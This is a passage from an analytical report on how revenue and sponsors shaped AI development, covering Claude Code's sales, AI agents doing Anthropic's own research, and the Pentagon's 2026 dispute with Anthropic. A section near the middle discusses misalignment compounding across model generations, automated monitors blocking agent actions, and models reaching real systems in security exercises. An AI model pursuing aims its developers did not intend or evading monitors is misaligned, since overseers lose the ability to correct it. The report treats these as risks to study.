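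Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, brought in only part of the company's income from programming. Its sales had reached a run rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026. That is 28 percent of the company's total at the end of 2025, but the total had probably grown by February, which would make the true share lower. Other companies also sell programming tools that run on Claude. One of them, Cursor, was both a customer of Anthropic and a competitor of Claude Code. It increased its annualised revenue tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Programming was very likely Anthropic's largest source of income, but it may or may not have supplied more than half.

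### Why programmers bought early

A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice. The agent searches the files for the code that handles payments, reads it, writes a change and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries another change.

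The tests make an unreliable model worth buying. If the agent has a 40 percent chance of fixing the fault on each attempt, it will probably fail the first time. Over four attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87

or 87 percent, assuming that the attempts are independent and the tests catch every mistake. Neither assumption is quite true, but an agent that drafts contracts has nothing like this at all. A lawyer has to read all four drafts, and might have written the contract in that time. Tests also supply verifiable rewards for training, so the same feature of programming helps both the seller and the buyer.

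Programmers were also well placed to try such a tool because they could install it themselves and judge its work. Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* (2026) describes them as quicker than other professions to adopt new technology. At Spotify, about two-thirds of the staff chose to use Claude Code, more than had taken up any similar product.

Technical skill may have mattered more for adopting Claude Code than for succeeding with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions for evidence of success, such as passing tests. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation succeeded almost as often as software engineers. Knowledge of the subject did help. An accountant who knows how a tax calculation should work can give the agent better instructions than a programmer who doesn't.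 However, the accountants who had tried a coding agent by then were probably not typical of their profession.

Customers who pay by volume also pay more as agents take on longer jobs. Anthropic charges by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A question to a chatbot might use 1,000 tokens, while an agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of code at each of 40 steps uses 2 million. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the question costs half a cent and the agent's job costs $10, so two such jobs would cost as much as a $20 monthly subscription. Real bills are lower because AI companies discount text that the model has already read, but the difference is still large. As a group, the customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even counting those who had left.

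Programmers are numerous and well paid, unlike the translators whom machines were meant to replace in the 1960s. A tool that does part of a programmer's job can cost thousands of dollars a year and still save the employer money.

### The side project

Claude Code began as a side project rather than a grand commercial plan. Boris Cherny built it in an experimental division of Anthropic that he compares to Bell Labs, and gave his colleagues access. Engineers across the company took it up so quickly that Amodei asked him, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?" Cherny told Ghaffary that he wasn't.

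Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025 and more widely in May. By mid-July its annualized revenue was over $200 million. The company says that figure reached $1 billion within six months of release, presumably counting from May. In February 2026 it was $2.5 billion, and by then some users were leaving Claude Code to work alone for more than 45 minutes at a time.

The chief executive's surprise is good evidence that Anthropic did not build its products in order of expected sales. It is weaker evidence about whether expected sales guided the choice of capabilities, because Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to write code before Cherny built anything with them. GitHub had also been charging for Copilot since 2022, so Anthropic knew that programmers would pay for help, but it was surprised by how readily they handed over whole tasks.

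Customers covered about 11 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in 2024, so investors paid for nearly all the research that made Claude Code possible. Customers began to pay for most of the company's work only after Claude Code had succeeded. Their money can explain why coding agents improved so fast in 2025 and 2026, but not why they were first built.

Anthropic has since tried to repeat Claude Code's success in health care, finance and law. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, said there were a few areas where the models could change how people work, and that "code happened to be the first one".

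### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon and $114.5 billion on computing from Google over the next seven to ten years. Both companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models.

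Reuters found that sales through the two cloud companies rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Anthropic warned investors that this arrangement could create conflicts of interest, because the cloud companies can see its prices and decide how much computing power it gets.

Cloud companies' investments in Anthropic are partly circular. If Google invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, Google gets its cash back, owns part of Anthropic and can report a large sale. But Anthropic doesn't count the investment as revenue, so this circular spending can't explain the growth in its sales, except for the part that comes from the cloud companies, which also buy from Anthropic for their own use.

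OpenAI argues that Anthropic inflates its revenue by billions of dollars through the way it accounts for cloud sales. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. These fees were about $351 million in 2025, or 8 percent of revenue. The same percentage of the $47 billion run rate in May 2026 would be about $3.6 billion, so OpenAI could be right about the size. Subtracting that amount would still have left Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

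Anthropic kept raising large sums from investors even though customers now cover nearly all of its operating costs. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Mowshowitz notes. It nevertheless sold shares to the public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A group including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion in shares privately.

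Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. Revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $67.8 billion over the same period, so if sales stopped growing, these commitments would exceed revenue even before salaries. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not anyone uses it, while around 80 percent of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, many of whom can use less. Investors used to pay for Anthropic's losses, but now they mainly carry the risk that demand for programming and other uses will be lower than the company expects.

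### Claude at work on Claude

Coding agents help AI researchers build better models, whereas XCON saved a lot of money in the 1980s but didn't help anyone invent better expert systems. AI researchers write software to prepare data, run training and test the results, so a better agent helps them build the next model sooner. Customers pay more for that model, and the revenue buys chips for the one after it.

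Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's work has changed. Until 2023 people wrote all the code. They then began to copy short passages from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. At a future stage the company calls "closing the loop", agents could build and train new models. Mowshowitz regards this stage as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, where the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach this stage.

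The most quoted measures of this loop track the amount of code. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Neither number means that research is going 45 times as fast. If writing code takes up a share p of an engineer's time, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

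1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 40 percent of an engineer's time and AI makes it 45 times faster, the engineer's work as a whole goes only 1.6 times faster, because the engineer still has to decide what to build, discuss it and check the code. The code may also be worth less. In an exchange published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in October 2025, one writer guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

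*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company average, which could rise because the company had hired better engineers. But the measured output included code, and code changes per engineer had grown about fivefold in six months. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports the researchers' caution that more code isn't necessarily better code.

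Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out an index based on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below that, it collaborates under close direction.

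Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its own records, including staff messages, and it can't easily show which work mattered most. A team might give Claude a thousand small repairs but decide for itself what kind of model to train, and that decision could affect progress more than all the repairs.

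METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is more useful, because it concerns the models' abilities rather than the code behind them. But the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What could limit the gain

A researcher with a faster agent still has to wait for experiments to run. Suppose an experiment takes one week to program and three weeks to run on all the chips the team has. If an agent writes the program in an hour, the cycle shrinks from four weeks to slightly more than three. The team could program ten experiments in the time it once needed for one, but it could still run only one every three weeks.

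How much this matters is a point of real disagreement. Suppose that if everyone at a laboratory worked L times as fast, overall progress would be L^a times as fast, where a is between zero and one. With a at one, experiments impose no limit. With a near zero, faster staff hardly help. In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that doubling the speed of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which was roughly fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers. Its author doubted the fourfold gain, and thought that working five times as fast would be enough to double progress. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about eight times. In the simple formula, these views look like this:

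| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Value of a | Progress if staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

METR's later finding counts against Anthropic's figure. If progress has already doubled, mostly because of AI, then either the staff are working tens of times as fast or, as seems much more likely, the limit is less severe than the company thought in April. The low end of METR's range would still fit Anthropic's view.

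Human attention is also in short supply. By August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that Claude spends about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, so even an infinitely fast Claude would shorten such a session by at most a fifth. People can get around this by running several agents at once or by checking less of the agents' work.

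The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the idea that faster programming leads to general AI. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he accepts that AI has become a useful coding tool and can improve some code very well, but argues that a machine able to do anything a person can do will require new ideas. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives his caution some support. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried the leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

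Marcus is right that writing code faster isn't the same as having a new idea. But researchers often find out which ideas are good by trying them, and agents let them try more. The loop can continue even if research doesn't produce every human ability at once, as long as each model is better at AI research than the last.

Some abilities will remain slow to develop however good the research becomes. Anthropic concedes in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that even a self-improving AI couldn't quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. Tasks that give quick feedback inside a computer would therefore pull further ahead of tasks that depend on slow events outside it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

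### Research before oversight

If revenue from programming funds AI development, AI research may be one of the first things AI learns to do well. It could do so while still poor at many ordinary jobs, and before anyone knows how to supervise it properly. If progress then doubles in speed, models expected in two years would arrive in one, and a safety method that needs two years of work would have to be ready in one.

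Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems able to build their own successors could make people more likely to lose control of them. It worries in particular about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Rare cases could compound as each model helps to build the next, The Decoder reports. Suppose a model does something harmful in one action out of 100,000, and the rate doubles with every generation because each model misses some of its own faults when it trains its successor. After ten generations the rate would be about one in 100. Nobody knows whether misalignment would grow like this, and good checks between generations could make it shrink.

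Anthropic already runs so many AI agents that checking them is difficult. In August 2026, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor examined each decision before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. So AI does nearly all the supervision as well as much of the work. This may be the only practical way to watch so many agents, but it depends on the monitors catching what a person would have caught.

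Monitoring can't help much if people misunderstand the setting where the agents are working. In 2026 four of Anthropic's models entered other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises, because someone had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight, but afterwards it suspended some security tests and riskier training exercises.

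AI could also speed up safety research, which would make the order in which capabilities arrive less worrying. In one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for the research that AI drove. The higher share is encouraging, but it is still small, and safety research often lacks the clear tests that make programming easy to automate.

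Anthropic has a commercial reason not to wait, having told investors that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase its revenue. It did postpone the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and it has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. OpenAI, Google and other competitors are selling coding agents to the same customers.

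## The Pentagon as a customer of frontier labs, 2025–2026

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. By 2025 it was mainly buying access to models that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors had built for programmers, office workers and the general public. Its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 comes close to a natural experiment, because a well-known customer left a frontier lab within months for reasons other than poor model performance.

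### Up to $200 million each

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and described its approach to adopting AI as "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025). In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found from the contracts that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The arrangement fell between a research grant and ordinary procurement, since the department paid to adapt models whose development others had already financed.

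A contract's ceiling is the most the department can spend under it, and the department hasn't announced how much it actually paid. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue. If that was also true in 2025, when revenue was $4.59 billion, all government agencies together paid Anthropic less than about $46 million that year, under a quarter of the ceiling on this one contract.

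Even the full $200 million would have equalled only about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, and an even smaller share of its costs. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so $200 million would cover about two days of it.

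The department could afford to spend much more. Defence leaders wanted $33.7 billion in 2026 for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). But OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter of that year, and at that rate the full $33.7 billion would have funded the company for less than five months. In the 1960s, ARPA could pay for most of the field partly because the research cost so little.

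### Two exceptions

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it dates its support for the military to June 2024. According to a later court petition by Anthropic, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had adapted for the government. Anthropic says the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" that September, while the two sides were negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

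In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these February dates from the appeals court's opinion.

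The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the exceptions protected nobody, and the issue was whether a supplier could decide how the military used something it had bought. Officials also worried that a company able to train limits into a model might one day block a lawful operation.

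Amodei accepted that the military, not a private company, should make operational decisions. He thought the two exceptions were different because they ruled out broad kinds of use and didn't interfere in particular missions. He also argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Parnell's assurance only partly addressed this, because a later secretary could change the policy without changing the contract.

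On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that description is accurate, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to the ones it had refused from Anthropic. The exact wording may have differed, or the disagreement may have become personal, but it is hard to tell because much of the contracts is still secret.

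### One label, two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the department either. Hegseth had earlier announced a wider ban that would have stopped defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the official letter covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them.

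The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how a difference in wording led to opposite results:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
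| Result in 2026 | Anthropic won on 27 August | The department won on 25 September, by two votes to one |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim." The judge found that Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith, which didn't make it a saboteur, and that the government had retaliated against it for its public statements.

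The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motives didn't matter under Section 4713 (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count as manipulating the product. The majority also thought that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, had caused the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the supply chain risk label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

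On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

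### The replacements

The department could get substitutes for Claude from other companies instead of developing its own. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their products on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) connects these agreements with the department's dispute with Anthropic. WinBuzzer notes that officials didn't disclose the value of the agreements or which models would arrive first.

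Emil Michael, the department's head of research, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, about a week after the 180-day deadline (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that people using Maven, a military data system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also said that depending on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because another company might have the best model a month later.

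Michael was defending his own policy, so his account of users' preferences is weaker evidence than the move away from Claude. Claude did intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations for the military, and other companies could take over most of that work in about six months. They already had models with broadly similar abilities, developed mainly for other customers. This fits the view that general models gain many abilities together, but it also fits the possibility that the labs copied one another.

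The department is small even as a group of users. More than 1.3 million of its personnel tried GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. That is about one-thousandth of the number of people who use ChatGPT every week.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the ban began, to $11.6 billion in the second. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but lost Pentagon sales can't explain much of that, since all government agencies together had supplied less than 1 percent of revenue. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the supply-chain-risk label during the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).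 By September the same court could cite reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion.

The indirect cost is harder to measure. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and make customers delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), though companies preparing to sell shares have good reason to list every conceivable risk. National Law Review suggests that some defence contractors may remove Claude altogether because they can't be sure whether the ban covers products such as accounting software with Claude built in. Any customers Anthropic lost this way were too few to stop its revenue from more than doubling in a quarter.

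There is less evidence about research, because Anthropic doesn't publish a budget for each line of work. METR found that the company's models were improving faster than before, which doesn't suggest a setback. Anthropic also kept developing cybersecurity capabilities, which the military would obviously want. In December, its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, became available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government to public-sector security teams that Anthropic had approved. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. The participants did the counting themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor, one analyst used a previous version to review eight working systems in 12 days,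 a job that had once taken a bigger team several months.

Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing or repairing it. Businesses that paid for coding agents therefore probably did more to develop this ability in AI models than the Pentagon did, and losing the Pentagon as a customer did little to weaken it.

This case is a limited test of whether sponsors matter, because the Pentagon was such a small customer. When ARPA stopped paying for Shakey in 1972, the work stopped because SRI had no other funder for it. Anthropic still had more than 99 percent of its revenue after losing the Pentagon's business in 2026. The case shows that the Pentagon no longer had much financial hold over Anthropic, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had lost Amazon or the software companies instead.

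### Asking a model to refuse less

The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four 2025 agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, said this seemed to be the first time anyone had seen the extent of the collaboration spelled out.

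*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, but it is disputed whether OpenAI agreed. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an updated contract with the same version number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and no document it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. The phrase is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses requests, but weaker evidence that it got one.

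Lowering a finished model's refusal rate changes its behaviour but doesn't necessarily give it new abilities. Suppose military analysts send a model 10,000 requests and it refuses 500, including one to compare the ranges of several missiles from their published manuals. The company retrains the model on examples of similar requests with full answers, and refusals fall to 100. The analysts get 400 more answers, but the model could already read a manual and compare two numbers. To check this, the company could ask the original model the same question about delivery vans. If it answers well, the retraining has changed only whether the model answers the missile question.

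A commercial model may never have been trained on a new kind of radar image, in which case rewording the prompt won't help it read one. Somebody has to supply thousands of labelled examples, which perhaps only the military has. If the Pentagon shared those examples and a company trained a model on them, that could bring forward an ability that no other customer was likely to order. The information exchange in the 2025 contracts might lead to something like this, but the public parts of the contracts don't show that it has.

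The distinction isn't exact, because retraining on military requests may also teach a model some jargon and the layout of an operations order. But these add little to a model that already writes well in dozens of formats. Refusals can also matter a great deal in practice, because a planner whose model won't answer is no better off than one whose model doesn't know the answer. The appeals court treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse as a change to how the product functioned.

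Little is known about the models that companies have already tuned for the government. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil in August 2026, and officials who had tried them spoke to Vincent anonymously. One required staff to run all work through AI at least once before presenting it. Another paid for Claude privately and said they could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems.

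The official blamed that twelvefold difference more on the software around the models than on the models themselves. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. The comparison is one person's impression, and people tend to remember their fastest results. Still, it suggests that the military gets some commercial abilities later than individual subscribers do, even after paying for its own version.

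### Defence money in universities

The department remains a large sponsor of university research. Carnegie Mellon, whose early AI work ARPA paid for, still gets 42 percent of its research funding from defence. But basic research is a small part of the military's research and development budget. In 2022 basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of that budget, and basic research got about a quarter of their combined share, or less than 2.5 percent of the total.

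In their study of calls for proposals, Widder and colleagues also traced how the department's ideas about AI changed between 2007 and 2023. They began with 46,175 calls from the government's public grants website, selected the 9,292 from the department, and kept only the PDF documents. They put these into a searchable database and used software to link calls issued every year under nearly the same title and to sort passages by subject. Then they closely read the calls from three of the recurring programmes and a selection of DARPA's calls that mentioned AI.

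The calls tended to follow fashions in the wider field. Network science became prominent in them around 2012, and deep learning appeared in a 2017 call. The department was sometimes slow to follow. It devoted a 2024 topic to generative adversarial networks, a way of training two networks against each other that researchers had invented ten years earlier. Officials usually praised an existing method, pointed out one problem that made it unsuitable for war, and asked for research on that problem. By 2023 a fellowship programme was also suggesting that neuroscience might help "make giant steps towards general AI".

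Until about 2020 the people running the same programmes distrusted deep learning. In 2018 they criticised its "crippling fragility" in one call and told applicants in several not to use it at all. By then deep learning had been winning image recognition contests for six years. The fragility was real, and it matters more in combat than in consumer photo software. But if these programmes had been AI's main source of money, the field might well have moved to large neural networks later than it did. Instead, advertising companies and investors paid for that work, and the department adopted the results.

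DARPA's calls also show that asking for a capability may do little to produce it. In 2010 the agency wanted a "smart camera" that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and infer what it hadn't seen. If someone carried a box inside and came out without it, the camera should conclude that the box was still there. The plan combined learning from examples with explicit reasoning about symbols. In 2022 DARPA again asked for a system combining the two, this time to analyse images and video with help from a human analyst. Agencies often build on earlier work, so the second call doesn't prove that the first programme failed, but the problem was evidently still unsolved after twelve years of interest from a rich sponsor.

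A call for proposals doesn't show who won the money or what they found. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative, not comprehensive. The analysis also depends on which passages they chose to read closely, and they are openly critical of military funding. A public grants website leaves out secret projects and most contracts with companies, where the department might be asking for quite different things.

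### Rules instead of purchases

Governments can affect frontier labs more through rules than as customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone to ensure compliance. This temporarily stopped all sales of both models, while the Pentagon's ban threatened less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models became available again.

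If a company expects the government to restrict any model that is too good at breaking into computers, it has a reason to work on that ability last, or to find ways of switching it off for most users. There is no sign yet that this has influenced what labs build. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, runs a voluntary scheme for testing models before their release.

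The US government can also influence AI development through the supply of chips. Its export restrictions had already pushed DeepSeek toward designs that save computation. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill defence orders ahead of others. If it used that power to take a tenth of the supply of AI chips, every lab would have fewer for training, and their models would probably gain the same abilities in the same sequence, a little later. The sequence would be more likely to change if the government used those chips for one kind of work that companies neglect, such as controlling drones.

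## Three tests of whether money sets the order

The Pentagon was such a small customer that its ban on Claude is weak evidence about whether payers change the order in which capabilities arrive. Three other cases are more useful because in each one the money and the difficulty of the problem differed enough to compare their effects. Chinese police forces gave some facial recognition companies much more data than others. Investors put billions of dollars into driverless cars long before the cars worked well. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, though few customers had asked for proofs. These cases help to choose between three explanations of the order: demand directs invention, technical difficulty determines it, or general models gain many abilities together.

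### Chinese police data

A facial recognition program learns from examples to match pictures of the same person taken from different angles and in different light. Chinese police forces collect huge numbers of these pictures with street cameras, and a company usually needs a police contract to use them. One such contract, from a city in Heilongjiang province in August 2018, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

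*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied whether these contracts also led companies to develop more software for private customers. They could, because a company can reuse what it has built. With some changes, a program that follows a suspect from camera to camera can follow a shopper around a store. But a police contract could also reduce commercial work by occupying the engineers who would have done it.

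The three economists gathered almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial recognition software. Of these companies, 1,095 had won at least one contract. Chinese companies must register new software and major upgrades with the government, so the economists could count each company's products. They trained a neural network on 13,000 hand-labelled descriptions to sort the products by intended customer.

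Comparing the winners with companies that won nothing would be misleading, since the police may choose companies that are already doing well. Beraja and his co-authors therefore compared winners with each other. They classed a contract as data-rich if the police force's district had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. Then they measured how each company's output changed after its first police contract. The effect of the extra data is

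effect = (change after a data-rich contract) − (change after a data-scarce contract)

The table gives the additional products per company after three years, allowing for each company's usual output and for trends across the industry:

| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

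The differences equal 20.2 percent of pre-contract commercial output and 51.9 percent of pre-contract government output. The margin of error is wide, ranging from about 0.8 to 2.9 extra products for commercial software. Both groups released many more products after their first contract, but this is weaker evidence because the police might have picked companies that were about to grow anyway.

### Other explanations for the difference

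The two groups of companies differed from the start. Those with data-rich contracts were about two and a half years older on average, had more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million) and had already released more software. Comparing each company with its own past removes the effect of any fixed advantage. A company whose output was already accelerating would still distort the result, but Beraja and colleagues found no sign of such acceleration in the two years before the contracts.

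The contracts also differed. A district with heavy surveillance may be richer, pay more or have officials who are more useful to know. The result held after the economists controlled for contract value, local income and the tasks involved. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded companies working for governments in their home province. Because they controlled for contract value, their estimate mostly reflects the effect of the data rather than the money.

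In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, her discussion of an early draft, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) questioned how the study measured that data. She imagined that Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000. Daqing would have more cameras per person, so a contract there would count as richer in data, although Harbin's cameras would probably record more faces. The published study's response is that dense cameras record the same face repeatedly, which is valuable for training. Using the total number of cameras instead of cameras per person also gave much the same result.

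Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that districts with many cameras might be better at spotting promising companies. If an official noticed an excellent team whose work had not yet led to more products, the company's past output wouldn't reflect the team's quality. The checks make this less likely but can't rule it out.

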